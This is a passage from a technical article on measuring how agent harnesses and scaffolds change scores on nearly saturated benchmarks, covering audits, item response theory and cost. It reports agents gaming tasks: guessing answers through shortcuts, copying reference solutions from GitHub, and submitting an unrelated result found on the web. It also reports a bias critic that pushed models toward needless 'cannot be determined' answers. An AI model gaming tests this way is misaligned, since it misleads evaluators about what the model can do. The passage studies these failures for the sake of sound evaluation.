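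V4-Pro left about two-thirds of the tasks unsolved with either harness, so a ceiling can't explain its small gain. Chance might explain at least the trend. In the Qwen family, the gain fell from 18 extra tasks to eight, and the paper gives no confidence intervals for that decline.

### Building whole programs

The same researchers got the opposite result when they gave the agents larger tasks. In ProgramBench, an agent receives a working program without its source code and has to rebuild it, which can take tens of thousands of lines of code. On a sample of 70 of these tasks, only the newest model in each family consistently did better with OpenCode. The pattern was similar on GitTaskBench, where the agent has to work out how to use an existing repository for some practical goal, but there the benefit began with somewhat weaker models.

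Across all 200 ProgramBench tasks, OpenCode raised Qwen3.7-Max's score from 42.9 to 51.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 45.1 to 52.5. With the same two harnesses, DeepSeek gained 7.3 points on ProgramBench but only 0.6 on SWE-bench Pro, and it had ample headroom on both. Neither the model's strength nor a ceiling effect can explain this difference, so it must come from the tasks or the way they were run.

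Hu and colleagues suggest one possible explanation, that developers may have trained recent models specifically on repairing issues, a task that has been a popular benchmark for years and follows a fairly fixed routine. A model that has learned the routine doesn't need a harness to impose it. Rebuilding a program is less familiar, and a good harness can still improve how the model goes about it. To see how, the researchers added components to mini-SWE-agent one at a time and then all together. Without the additions, Qwen3.7-Max ran the original version of the program jq 133 times, and its copy passed 25% of the tests. With all of them, it ran the original 43 times and its copy passed 68%. With another program, calcurse, the problem was too few runs rather than too many. The model ran the original only three times before starting to write. With all the additions, it ran the original 45 times,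 and the share of tests passed rose from 62% to 75%.

Adding components to the harness did not always help, even for these models. For Qwen3.7-Max, dedicated tools for reading and editing files added 4.6 points, and helper agents designed for this kind of task added 5.9. But a component that compressed the session history lowered the score by 4.9 points, probably because it removed requirements that the model needed later. DeepSeek-V4-Pro showed the same pattern. A harness can therefore raise a strong model's overall score even when some of its parts lower it.

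The experiments also used a limit of 300 steps, instead of ProgramBench's usual 1,000, to save money. The lower limit may have favored OpenCode, which lets a model make several tool calls in one step, but the average run with mini-SWE-agent stayed well below the limit.

### Trends that depend on the comparison

A harness can greatly affect how well a very small model scores. In *Harness Leverage Across Model Size*, Wang and Huang (2026) ran five harnesses on four models small enough for a home graphics card, from 0.75 to 4.7 billion parameters. Each of the 18 tasks required particular files, which a program checked, giving partial credit. With the smallest model, the best harness, Mingbird, averaged 66 out of 100, while the other four all scored below 20.

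Much of that difference came from preventing the model from getting stuck repeating the same call. In one run with a rival harness called pi, the smallest model tried to list a folder, got an error, and repeated the command until it had made 274 calls and filled its context. Mingbird blocked the repeated call and cleared part of the context, and the model finished the task. Turning off one of the rules that block repeated calls lowered scores by 41 points on average. A model that doesn't get stuck in such loops gains nothing from the rule.

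That suggests the effect should decline steadily with model size, but the study can't establish that it does. The table shows four measures of the effect, all in points.

| Model size | Best minus worst harness | Mingbird minus best rival | Mingbird minus goose | Same, without tasks both solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 billion | 65 | 46 | 52 | 52 |
| 1.9 billion | 60 | 25 | 25 | 28 |
| 3.7 billion | 79 | −6 | 48 | 52 |
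| 4.7 billion | 78 | 7 | 26 | 44 |

The gap between best and worst grows because the worst harness stays near the bottom. It is usually mini-swe-agent, which requires every reply to include a command in a format that the Qwen models often failed to produce. The lead over the best rival shrinks because pi, which was nearly useless with the smallest model, scored 89 with the largest. The lead over goose, the rival that Wang and Huang had chosen in advance, halves between the smallest model and the largest. But with the largest model, both harnesses got full marks on many tasks. Without those tasks, the lead falls only from 52 points to 44. This correction probably goes too far, since tasks that both harnesses solve are also evidence that the harness matters less. The 3.7-billion model comes from a different family from the other three, so the jump in that row may have nothing to do with size.

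Wang and Huang built Mingbird and modeled the test tasks on the ones they had used to develop it. Repeating the same configuration could move Mingbird's average by as much as 23 points. The size of its lead is therefore uncertain, but their warning about trends is sound and applies equally to the larger studies. Starace's gap is also a difference between best and worst and mixes model families.

How much a harness seems to add depends on the harness it is compared with. With these small models, mini-swe-agent is the worst of five harnesses, but with DeepSeek-V4-Pro it nearly matched OpenCode on software repair. A minimal harness leaves more for the model to do, and a stronger model copes better with that. This is partly why a richer harness seems to add less when the model is stronger.

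### Small gains and large losses on safety tests

Scaffolds can also change how safely a model behaves. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) analyzes 60,112 responses by six models to four safety benchmarks. The models received the questions either directly or through one of three scaffolds. One benchmark, BBQ, tests for social bias with multiple-choice questions about short passages. Some passages contain the answer, while others are ambiguous, so the right answer is that one can't tell.

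One scaffold added a critic, which was the same model instructed to look for unsafe, biased or incorrect statements. The model could then revise its answer once. This raised accuracy from 96.8% to 98.6% on the ambiguous passages but lowered it from 84.9% to 67.9% on the passages that contained the answer. An evaluator who used only the ambiguous passages, where the score was already nearly perfect, would have missed the 17-point loss.

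The two changes are about the same size in log-odds, +0.85 and −0.98. This fits the simple explanation that the critic made the models more likely to answer "can't tell" whatever the passage said. In a follow-up experiment, Gringras kept the number of calls the same and made the instructions to look for bias more aggressive. All six models became less accurate on BBQ, and their answers drifted toward "cannot be determined" even when the passage settled the question. Claude Opus 4.6, which started with the highest score, lost 2.3 points, and Mistral Large 2, which started with the lowest, lost 22. The difference remains in log-odds, at about −0.5 against −1.4, so on this test the scaffold's bad instructions affected the stronger model less.

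Another of the scaffolds, map-reduce, lowered scores even for strong models. It splits a question into parts and passes them to separate calls. Averaged over the safety benchmarks, it lowered Opus's score by 15.5 points and DeepSeek V3.2's by 15.1, although Opus had started 15 points higher. Llama 4, which had the lowest starting score of the six models, gained 0.9. The scaffold usually failed to pass the answer options on to the separate calls, and even a capable model can't choose well among options it doesn't see. When Gringras restored the options in a test on 200 questions, Opus recovered about 91% of what it had lost, but Llama 4 recovered nothing. These are safety scores, so a higher baseline doesn't necessarily mean a more capable model.

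### What the results share and where they conflict

Most of these results fit the idea that a scaffold helps when it addresses a weakness the model has and the model is able enough to use it. A model that is too weak can't follow the procedure, as with DeepSeek-R1 in OpenCode or Haiku with the plan it had written for itself. A model that no longer has the weakness gains little. If this is right, the gain on a given kind of task would rise and then fall as models improve, and it would peak with stronger models on harder tasks. None of the studies was designed to test this, and an idea that allows for both rising and falling gains is easy to fit to the data afterwards.

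The studies conflict on the claim that scaffolds matter less for the strongest current models. These models gained little from a richer harness on software repair, but they gained more than weaker models did on whole programs. On GAIA, the result depends on how lost attempts and unequal tools are treated. The claim may hold for one kind of work and fail for another, even with the same model and scaffold.

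The general trend is therefore a poor guide for the team with the skill file. A newer model could increase or reduce the gain from the file, so the team would have to repeat the comparison after an upgrade, using tasks the new model still fails on its own.

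## Getting more from the tasks already in hand

The tasks in a nearly saturated test can still be useful, and writing harder ones is slow. Some recorded failures may be due to mistakes in the test, and some successes may not be genuine. Two scaffolds that solve the same tasks can also differ in how reliably and cheaply they solve them.

*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) studies all of this on one benchmark, CORE-Bench Hard. Each of its 45 tasks gives an agent the code and data of a published scientific paper, with a README file but no instructions for running the code. The agent has to install the code's dependencies, run the code, and answer questions about the results. When a submission using Claude Code came close to a perfect score, the researchers audited the tasks instead of retiring them.

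### Auditing failures and successes

The audit found errors in 15 tasks and shortcuts in 20. Four tasks had both, so 31 of the 45 had some fault. Of the 15 tasks with errors, seven had graders that rejected acceptable answers, four were impossible, three had unclear questions, and one had a wrong answer key. One of the impossible tasks required the agent to download data from an address that no longer worked. The wrong key gave the lowest value on an axis instead of the highest.

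The shortcuts let an agent answer without reproducing the paper's results. One question asked for the label of the blue line in a plot, which an agent could guess from the plotting program's default color order. Another asked for a number that an agent could get by counting rows in a data file.

These faults would have been hard to find earlier because weaker agents often got stuck on conflicts between software versions and never got far enough to use a shortcut or have a correct answer rejected.

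To find the faults, Nadgir and colleagues had language models check the log of each attempt against written criteria. People then read the logs of all the failed tasks and of every task the models had flagged. What they did with a task depended on what they found:

| Grade | What the reviewers found | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Fail | The agent's method and result were correct | Repair the question, key or grader |
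| Fail | The agent made a mistake | Keep the task |
| Fail | The task needed data or software that nobody could get | Remove the task |
| Pass | The agent ran the code, or at least the part it needed | Keep the task |
| Pass | The agent guessed, or copied the answer from an existing file | Remove the task |

In the end they removed 16 tasks, repaired 15 and added ten new ones. The result is CORE-Bench v1.1, with 39 tasks.

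The team with the skill file has only a handful of failures, so it should read them all. It can read a sample of the successes, but a sample without shortcuts gives limited assurance about the rest. If the team reads 30 of its 96 successes and finds none, as many as seven of the other 66 could still contain a shortcut, at the 95% confidence level.

The team should also read logs from both sides of the comparison, because a scaffold can make a shortcut easier to take. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) audited the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro and report in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that a leading model had copied the reference solution from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model solved only 237 of those 351. The other 114 make up about 16% of the test. An evaluator who compared agents with and without internet access on these tasks could have mistaken copying for a large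 gain in programming ability.

For the first part of that audit, a language model compared each task's instructions with its hidden tests and reference solution, without running anything, and a person reviewed the flags. This flagged 161 tasks. Then the researchers ran four combinations of model and harness on every task, and a language model judged whether the agent or the task caused each failure. This flagged 54 tasks, including 39 that the first part had missed. In one of them, the instructions led agents to report an app's name as "Sample.app", but the hidden test expected "Sample".

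Automated flags still need human review. Engineers spent 404 hours on the 200 flagged tasks, and 43 of those tasks needed no change. When an engineer rewrote a task's instructions, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution had to solve it from the new text. The repair counted only if that solution passed the hidden tests. After a final review of the whole set, Dan and colleagues had repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89, which together made up 66% of the benchmark. Many of the repairs changed only the grading files.

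An audit can bias a comparison. If the team excuses failures in runs with the skill file but not in runs without it, the file will look better than it is. The reviewers should therefore read the logs without knowing which runs used the file, as far as possible, and the team should apply every correction to both scores.

### When 96% is the true ceiling

Suppose four of the team's 100 tasks have graders that reject every correct answer. Then no agent can score above 96%. A model that solves the other 96 has no headroom, so even a perfect scaffold would show no gain. If the team drops the four tasks, the baseline becomes 96 out of 96.

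In the running example, the model scored 97 with the skill file, so at most three of the tasks can be impossible. But a model can sometimes pass a faulty task by luck. CORE-Bench, for example, had a question whose answer changed from one run of the code to the next. If the team's extra success came from a task like that, it isn't evidence that the skill file helped.

Shortcuts can inflate the baseline score. If the team finds that the model used shortcuts on 12 of its 96 successes, and the model solves only six of those tasks after the team repairs them, the baseline falls from 96% to 90%. A scaffold could then help on six more tasks.

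Neither published audit restored much headroom. On CORE-Bench v1.1, the best agent scored 100% and several others scored 97.4%. On the repaired SWE-Bench Pro, the best system solved 99.4% of 642 tasks. Repairs raised some scores there. Before the repair, every combination in the audit had failed 18 of the 27 tasks in a group with repaired instructions. Afterward, all the leading systems solved 15. Nadgir and colleagues also built a set of 19 similar tasks, mostly from fields that CORE-Bench had not covered, such as physics and engineering. Two of the 12 agents they tested solved them all, so more tasks of the same kind would not have helped much.

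### Using statistics to find suspect tasks

Reading every log is impractical on a test with thousands of tasks. If many models have taken the test, their results can help identify which tasks' logs to read first. Stronger models should solve a task more often than weaker ones. When they do worse, the answer key may be wrong, with the stronger models agreeing on the right answer and being marked wrong for it.

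A simple way to check a task is to correlate whether each model passed it with that model's average score on the other tasks. A task is suspect if the correlation is near zero or negative.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, use a more refined version. For each task they fit two curves for the chance that a model's answer matches the key, given the model's ability. One curve must approach 100% for very able models, and the other must approach 0%. They then compute

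Δℓ = ℓ(ceiling 0) − ℓ(ceiling 1)

where ℓ is the average log-likelihood per model, a measure of how well the curve fits. A positive value means that the results look more like those of a task with a wrong key.

They applied this to results from 114 models on seven multiple-choice benchmarks. Of the 200 most suspect tasks, 95% had wrong answer keys. The simple correlation reached 88%, and counting how many of the ten strongest models disagreed with the key reached 91.5%, so an evaluator without curve-fitting software loses little. These figures exclude tasks with no clear best answer, and they rely on GPT-5.4 to judge which keys were wrong, because there were too many tasks (about 20,000) to check by hand.

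The method needs results from many models. With 57 models, 97% of the top 100 flags were right, but the figure fell to 90% with 29 models, 85% with 15 and 71% with seven. A team that has tested only one model can often afford to run a dozen older or cheaper ones. For public benchmarks, the results may already exist. The position paper *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that evaluators should publish the result of every task instead of only the total. Its accompanying archive, OpenEval, contains more than 10.7 million responses to over 160,000 tasks, with 11 to 252 models per dataset.

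On a nearly saturated test, these statistics have a serious limitation, because they can't always distinguish a broken task from a sound one. If a broken grader rejects every model's answer, strong and weak models get the same score, and the task looks the same as one that is merely very hard. Before fitting their curves, Land and Bikel removed tasks on which all the generative models agreed, and they analyzed the unanimous failures separately. Strong models can also agree on a tempting wrong answer, which looks just like an error in the key, and a task with a shortcut may simply look easy. The flags show which logs to read, but finding out what went wrong still requires reading them.

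### Consistency over repeated runs

Once the tasks are sound, the team can measure more than the share of tasks solved. People who use an agent every day care whether it solves the same kind of task each time. The team can measure this with repeated runs, which may also reveal some room for improvement.

The model in the earlier example, which always solves 90 tasks and solves each of the other ten 60% of the time, has an average score of 96%. But its chance of solving any given one of those ten on all five attempts is 0.6⁵, or about 8%, so it solves only about 91 tasks all five times. If a scaffold raised the 60% to 95%, the average score would rise by 3.5 points, while the share of tasks solved all five times would rise by about 7 points. The stricter measure doesn't help with impossible tasks, which fail on every run with or without the scaffold.

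Nadgir and colleagues ran five GPT models in the Codex harness five more times each on CORE-Bench v1.1. The more accurate models gave the same result on repeated attempts more often, and their token use varied less. Five models are thin evidence, and the link between accuracy and consistency is partly arithmetic, because a model that passes nearly every task has few chances to be inconsistent. The consistency measure also counts a task that fails every time as consistent, so a scaffold that turned an occasional success into a certain failure would raise the score. Evaluators should therefore report consistency next to accuracy.

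The agents' confidence estimates left far more room for improvement. After each task, the researchers asked the agent how likely its answer was to be right. The agents passed 93% of the time, but their average stated confidence was 32%. None was clearly better than random guessing at telling its own successes from its failures. They reported less confidence when more of their commands had failed, although failed commands were unrelated to the final result. A scaffold that made these estimates more accurate would help people decide which answers to check by hand, and a test with a 93% pass rate could still measure much of the improvement.

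### Tokens, money and time

Evaluators can measure how a scaffold changes cost, which isn't capped at 100% the way a score is. A nearly saturated test suits this comparison because the agent finishes almost every task both with and without the scaffold, so evaluators can compare the cost of the same completed work.

On CORE-Bench v1.1, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 at high reasoning effort both scored 97.4% in the same harness, but GPT-5.3-Codex cost about 60% less. This example compares models, but an evaluator can also compare the costs of scaffolds that score the same.

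Comparing scaffolds by tokens used can give a different result from comparing them by cost, because providers usually charge less for text that the model has recently processed and stored (caching). Some of the harnesses that Nadgir and colleagues tested cached heavily, while CORE-Agent, a research scaffold, did not cache at all. An evaluator should therefore record input, cached and output tokens separately, along with the prices on the day. For a skill file, the count should include the tokens used to read the file.

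The time people spend is harder to measure but often matters more. Nadgir and colleagues had five researchers try to reproduce results from 20 papers in 50 sessions, half with Codex running GPT-5.4 and half without AI, and randomly assigned the papers and conditions. Sessions without AI lasted 2.11 times as long. Five of them reached the three-hour limit, while no session with Codex did, so the true difference was probably larger. Researchers reproduced the published value in 18 of the 25 sessions with Codex and 15 of the 25 without AI.

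The participants were authors of the study and knew when they had the agent, which could have affected how fast they worked. The study also compared having an agent with having none. To test a scaffold, the evaluator would give everyone the agent and add the scaffold in a random half of the sessions.

### One scaffold at 100% and 51%

CORE-Bench v1.1 can no longer separate the best agents by accuracy, but it still shows large differences between some scaffolds.

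| Scaffold | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Agent | 82.1% | 100% | 51.3% |
| Claude Code or Codex | 89.7% | 92.3% | 94.9% |
| OpenCode | 82.1% | 82.1% | 84.6% |

CORE-Agent had the best score in the study with Opus 4.6 and the worst with GPT-5.4, which left 49 points of headroom on the same test. An evaluator who tried CORE-Agent only with Opus 4.6 would have called the test saturated and the scaffold excellent.

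Chance does not explain the low score. At the same reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 in Codex solved 17 of the 19 tasks it had failed in CORE-Agent, and it failed none that it had solved there. If the two scaffolds were equally good, 17 changed outcomes would all go the same way about once in 65,000 comparisons. With Opus 4.6, CORE-Agent's lead over Claude Code is much weaker evidence of a difference between scaffolds, because it comes from only three tasks, which would all go the same way a quarter of the time by chance.

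Differences in the logs may explain why the models fared so differently in CORE-Agent. In one task, the links to the data pointed to a folder that did not exist. Opus 4.6 deleted the links and made new ones. GPT-5.4 searched the web for the paper's results and submitted a result from a different experiment. GPT-5.4 also read its answer off an image of a figure in 56% of its CORE-Agent runs and 1% of its Codex runs. Across the study, reading answers from images this way worked 93% of the time after the paper's code had run cleanly, but about half the time when the agent had given up on the original code.

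Time limits may explain some of the other differences. CORE-Agent had five hours per task, while the other scaffolds had 45 minutes. Five of Claude Code's seven failures with the two Opus models were timeouts, and in one of them the agent had already calculated the right answer. Reasoning settings differed too. Opus 4.6 used extended reasoning in Claude Code but not in CORE-Agent or OpenCode, and GPT-5.4 had a higher reasoning setting in OpenCode than in the other two.

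Software versions can matter even more. With GPT-5.1, version 0.122 of Codex scored about 40% higher than the later version 0.130.0, where the model ran about two-thirds as many commands. A harness that updates itself halfway through a test could easily hide the effect of a skill file.

The table also lists a gain of zero for Opus 4.5, which scored 82.1% in both CORE-Agent and OpenCode. Nadgir and colleagues found that the outcomes still differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. Some of these differences must be due to chance or to the reasoning settings, since each scaffold was run once.

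### A harness that mainly changed the cost

Dan and colleagues ran three open-weight models on the repaired SWE-Bench Pro in the harnesses mini-SWE-agent, OpenCode and Pi. OpenCode and Pi have their own tools for reading, searching and editing files. Each combination of model and harness made one counted attempt at each of the 642 tasks.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
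| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

The researchers conclude that the harness mostly affects how many tokens a model uses. Kimi K3 fits this best, using 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent, while its scores stayed within 1.7 points of each other. The harness made little difference to GLM-5.3's scores or its token use, which was 3.5 to 3.7 million per solved task in all three harnesses. Inkling is an exception because it scored 5.8 to 7.5 points lower in Pi than in the other two.

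Even for Kimi K3, using fewer tokens may mean solving fewer tasks. Going by the measured scores, a company that moved 1,000 such tasks from mini-SWE-agent to Pi would halve its token use per solved task but could expect about 15 more failures, though that difference could be due to chance. The 1.7-point gap between Pi and OpenCode was statistically significant, but a fault in the setup may account for part of it. Both harnesses put a different version of the program Node on the agent's path than the grader used, which sometimes made the grader crash. Kimi K3 lost five tasks in Pi and two in OpenCode this way, which could explain up to half a point of the gap.

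The choice of harness accounted for 0.3% of the variation in whether an attempt succeeded, compared with 2.7% for the model and 32% for the task. Most of the rest was variation between runs. The harness figure is low partly because scores were already near the maximum, so it is weak evidence that the choice of harness matters little on harder tasks.

With the same model and harness, a typical failed run produced 1.6 to 2.0 times as much text as a typical successful one. So a team that measures cost only on tasks the model solves will probably underestimate the cost of harder ones.

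### Judging the records of solved tasks

Two agents can reach the same correct answer in very different ways, one directly and the other after a long series of mistakes. The full record of an attempt, including the model's reasoning, messages and tool calls, is known as a transcript. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tests whether transcripts of solved tasks can predict how well a model will do on harder tasks. Its most successful method has a language model compare transcripts in pairs:

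1. The researchers group models by the half-year of their release. Models from one half-year serve as references, and the aim is to predict the capability of models from the next.
2. They call a task saturated if the three strongest reference models all solved it. They use the remaining, harder tasks only to measure each model's actual capability, θ, with item response theory.
3. For up to 100 saturated tasks, a judge reads two correct transcripts of the same task from different models. The judge is itself one of the three strongest reference models. Its instructions say that one of the two models is more capable and ask which one. It sees each pair in both orders.
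4. The researchers count how often the judge prefers each model. If it prefers a model in w of n comparisons with another, the log-odds of a win are about ℓ = ln((w + 1) / (n − w + 1)).
5. Comparisons between reference models, whose capabilities are known, show how strongly the judge's preferences follow real differences. The researchers fit a slope k so that ℓ ≈ k × (difference in θ).
6. Each comparison between a new model and a reference r then gives an estimate, θ = θᵣ + ℓ/k. The researchers average these estimates, giving more weight to benchmarks on which the judge was more reliable and pulling the result slightly toward the average reference model.

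For example, suppose the judge prefers a new model in 60 of 80 comparisons with a reference model whose capability is 1.0. The log-odds are ln(61/21), or about 1.07. If k is 2, the new model's estimated capability is about 1.5.

Over 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, this method had a mean squared error of 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a prediction that used only the saturated scores. The typical error therefore fell from about 1.2 units of θ to 0.5. For comparison, the eight coding models from early 2026 spanned about one unit from weakest to strongest.

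The fivefold figure somewhat overstates the method's advantage, because the baseline prediction is weak. Every model gets a perfect score on tasks chosen because it solved them, so the baseline assumed that each new model would match the average of the previous half-year. Since models have been improving, a guess that followed the trend would probably have done better. But other ways of using the transcripts were compared with the same baseline and did much worse. Having a judge rate one transcript at a time gave an error of 1.01, and a formula based on features such as length and the frequency of hedging words gave 0.86.

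The paired comparisons worked best in coding and cybersecurity, where agents take many steps and can differ in many ways. In science and mathematics, the improvement over the baseline was not statistically significant. The method was also less accurate on more thoroughly saturated tasks. Its error rose from 19% to 49% of the baseline's when the researchers kept only tasks that every reference and target model had solved.

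Its worst failure came with the first reasoning models, in early 2025. Judges from late 2024 underestimated these models' mathematical ability by 2.1 to 3.0 units. The mean squared error was 6.20 for the five reasoning models and 0.24 for the three other models of the same period. Hiding the reasoning text from the judge reduced the error to 3.37, which was still far higher than for the other models, and the reduction could be due to chance. The new models solved problems differently, and the link that the judge's calibration relied on no longer held.

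More comparisons don't necessarily fix such errors. In at least one case, the predictions from paired comparisons got worse as the researchers added tasks, which suggests that the judge had a consistent bias. The full procedure also cost $55 to $105 per half-year of models.

### How a scaffold could mislead the judge

The researchers validated this method for comparing models, not for comparing one model with and without a scaffold. This matters because a scaffold can change how a transcript looks without changing what the model can do.

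One of the paper's own examples shows the danger. Two models correctly answered a question about the energy levels of a simple quantum system. The weaker one recalled the result and briefly justified it. The stronger one wrote out a derivation that mistakenly gave the sum of two squared values as 1 instead of 2. The judge preferred the derivation whichever answer came first, praised its rigor, and never mentioned the mistake. It picked the right model, but for including a derivation rather than for getting it right. With a skill file that instructed it to write out its derivations, the weaker model might have won the same praise.

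Calibration does not protect against this. The slope k comes from differences between models, where a more thorough transcript may well go with greater ability. A scaffold that includes instructions to be thorough breaks that link, much as the first reasoning models did. The bias could also go the other way, because a skill with a ready-made script might let the model do very good work in one command and leave a short, unimpressive transcript.

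The judge may also recognize which side a transcript came from, since a run with a skill file usually includes the command that opened the file. The team could remove that command, but removing larger parts of the transcript is risky. When the researchers hid the models' reasoning, the prediction error rose three- to fourfold in coding, cybersecurity and science.

Counting specific events the team defined in advance is safer. In the CORE-Bench logs, for example, agents that found the cause of a problem and fixed it directly succeeded 95% of the time, while those that abandoned the original code and rewrote it succeeded 68% of the time. The difference was about the same on the 26 tasks where Nadgir and colleagues saw both approaches, so task difficulty alone does not explain it. Codex used direct fixes 82% of the time and CORE-Agent 49%. If a skill file made direct fixes more common on tasks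 the model already solves, that would be a good reason to expect a gain on harder tasks, but the gain itself would still need to be measured.

A team that still wants to use a judge can test it with a placebo scaffold, a text of the same length and form as the skill file but without its useful content. If the judge picks transcripts made with the placebo over those made with no scaffold about as often as it picks transcripts made with the real file, it is probably responding to style.

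## Estimating task difficulty and the scaffold's effect on one scale

A skill file that adds one point on easy tasks and 20 points on hard ones may have improved the model equally in both cases. To check this, an evaluator needs to measure task difficulty on the same scale as model ability and the scaffold's effect. Item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models from educational and psychological testing, provides such a scale.

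### From a table of results to a scale

IRT starts from a table of which models solved which tasks. In this invented example, 1 is a success, 0 is a failure, and a dash means the model did not attempt the task.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Model B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Model C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Model D | – | – | 1 | 1 | 0 |

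Model D solved 67% of the tasks it attempted and model B solved 60%, but D attempted only the three hardest. IRT takes account of this by estimating an ability for each model and a difficulty for each task. The simplest version, known as the one-parameter or Rasch model, assumes that

log-odds(success) = θ − β

where θ is the model's ability and β is the task's difficulty. A model has a 50% chance on a task whose difficulty equals its ability. If its ability is one unit higher than the difficulty, the chance is 73%, and if it is four units higher, the chance is 98%.

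This one-parameter model assigns the same ability to any two test-takers that attempt the same tasks and solve the same number, whichever tasks they solved, so B and C tie. When everyone attempts the same tasks, the model's ranking is the same as ranking by the number solved. Its advantages are a scale with no ceiling and a way to compare results from different sets of tasks.

### Fitting the model

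A program looks for the abilities and difficulties that make the observed table most probable. One way to do this, which Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, use for a slightly richer model, is to alternate. The program holds the difficulties fixed and finds the best ability for each model, then holds the abilities fixed and finds the best difficulties, and repeats until the values settle. In the one-parameter model, the best ability is the one at which the expected number of successes equals the actual number:

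number solved = Σ 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − βⱼ))

where the sum runs over the tasks that the model attempted.

The data can't determine the scale's zero point. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the differences, and therefore all the predictions, unchanged. The evaluator has to fix the zero point, for example by setting the average difficulty to zero. Abilities from two separate fits are not comparable unless the fits share a zero point.

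A perfect score also gives no finite estimate of ability. Every term in the sum is less than 1, so the expected number of successes is always below the number of tasks, and the fit keeps improving as θ grows. The usual solution is a prior, an assumption made before seeing the results about which abilities are plausible. Suppose a model solves all of 100 tasks with a difficulty of 0. With a normal prior of mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the best estimate of its ability is about 3.4, which means a 97% chance of success on each task. With a standard deviation of 3, the same results give an estimate of about 5.2, or a 99.4% chance, so the difference comes entirely from the prior.

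Tasks have the same problem. Every model that attempted Task 1 solved it and no model solved Task 5, so neither task has a finite difficulty estimate without a prior, and neither helps separate the models.

For this reason, IRT can't precisely estimate a scaffold's effect from a saturated test. Suppose the model always solves 90 of the team's tasks, and solves six of the other ten without the skill file and seven with it. If those ten are equally hard, the estimated effect of the file is 0.44 units of log-odds, with a standard error of 0.94. The 95% interval runs from about −1.4 to 2.3, so the file could be harmful or multiply the odds of success by ten. The other 90 tasks hardly narrow this range.

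### Discrimination and guessing

The one-parameter model assumes that success depends equally strongly on ability for every task. The two-parameter model adds a discrimination, a, for each task:

log-odds(success) = a(θ − β)

Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving a task, and a scaffold adds one unit to the model's ability. The chance rises to 62% if the task's discrimination, a, is 0.5, to 73% if a is 1, and to 88% if a is 2. Tasks with high discrimination therefore show a scaffold's effect more clearly, if their difficulty is close to the model's ability.

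The evaluator now has to fix the scale's unit as well as its origin, because doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every discrimination changes no prediction. Fitting is also less reliable because, as Takayama and Shimizu point out, the formula multiplies unknown quantities together, so the program may return values that are not the best ones. Running it from several starting points is a simple check.

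On multiple-choice tests, even a model with very low ability gets some answers right. The three-parameter model allows for this with a guessing rate, c:

P(success) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^−a(θ − β))

For a question with four options, the guessing parameter c might be about 0.25. On a task two units above a model's ability, with a discrimination of 1, a scaffold that adds one unit of ability raises the chance of success from 12% to 27% if guessing is impossible, and from 34% to 45% if c is 0.25. Guessing therefore hides part of the gain. Most agent tasks, such as repairing a program, are hard to solve by guessing, so evaluators can usually leave c out.

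### Adding the scaffold

Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, split an agent's ability into one part for the model and one for the scaffold:

log-odds(success) = θ(model) + θ(scaffold) − β(task)

The origin is arbitrary here too, because adding 1 to every model's ability and subtracting 1 from every scaffold's leaves every predicted probability of success unchanged. Only differences between scaffolds are meaningful. If the evaluator sets the baseline scaffold's ability to zero, another scaffold's ability is the amount by which it shifts the log-odds of success on every task.

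Suppose a model has an ability of 2 and a scaffold is worth 1.

| Task difficulty | Without the scaffold | With the scaffold | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 98.2% | 99.3% | 1.1 |
| 0 | 88.1% | 95.3% | 7.2 |
| 2 | 50.0% | 73.1% | 23.1 |

The scaffold adds one unit of log-odds on every task, but the gain in score ranges from about 1 to 23 percentage points. On a test with equal numbers of all three kinds of task, the average score would rise from 78.8% to 89.2%. Converting those two averages to log-odds gives a shift of only 0.80. Estimating each task's difficulty recovers the full unit, if the assumption of a constant shift is right.

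An evaluator can separate the effects of models and scaffolds only if shared models or scaffolds link the results. If two models ran only in one scaffold and two others only in another, a difference between the pairs could come from either the models or the scaffolds. Statistical software that uses priors will still return an estimate, but Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) warn in *Agent Evaluation Reliability* that priors can't make up for missing links. The results don't need to include every pairing, though. In the nine Holistic Agent Leaderboard benchmarks they analyzed, one scaffold appears on eight, and another links the ninth to the rest.

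### Evidence from coding leaderboards

Ge and colleagues fitted the additive model to public results from four coding benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro, Terminal-Bench 2.0 (tasks in a computer terminal) and GSO (making programs run faster). The same pairing of model and scaffold rarely appears on two leaderboards, but individual models and scaffolds often do. The researchers used these overlaps to put 74 models, 72 scaffolds and all the tasks on one scale.

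They measured the model's predictions by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen failure. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. To test additivity, they hid randomly chosen results and predicted them with both the additive model and ordinary IRT, which gives every pairing of model and scaffold its own ability. The additive model's AUC was at most 0.005 lower on any of the four benchmarks. They also ran a harder test on pairings left out of the fitting data, which still included the model and the scaffold separately.

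| | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Task's average success rate only | 0.852 | 0.839 |
| Additive model | 0.930 | 0.923 |
| Ordinary IRT fitted to all results, including the hidden ones | 0.949 | 0.935 |

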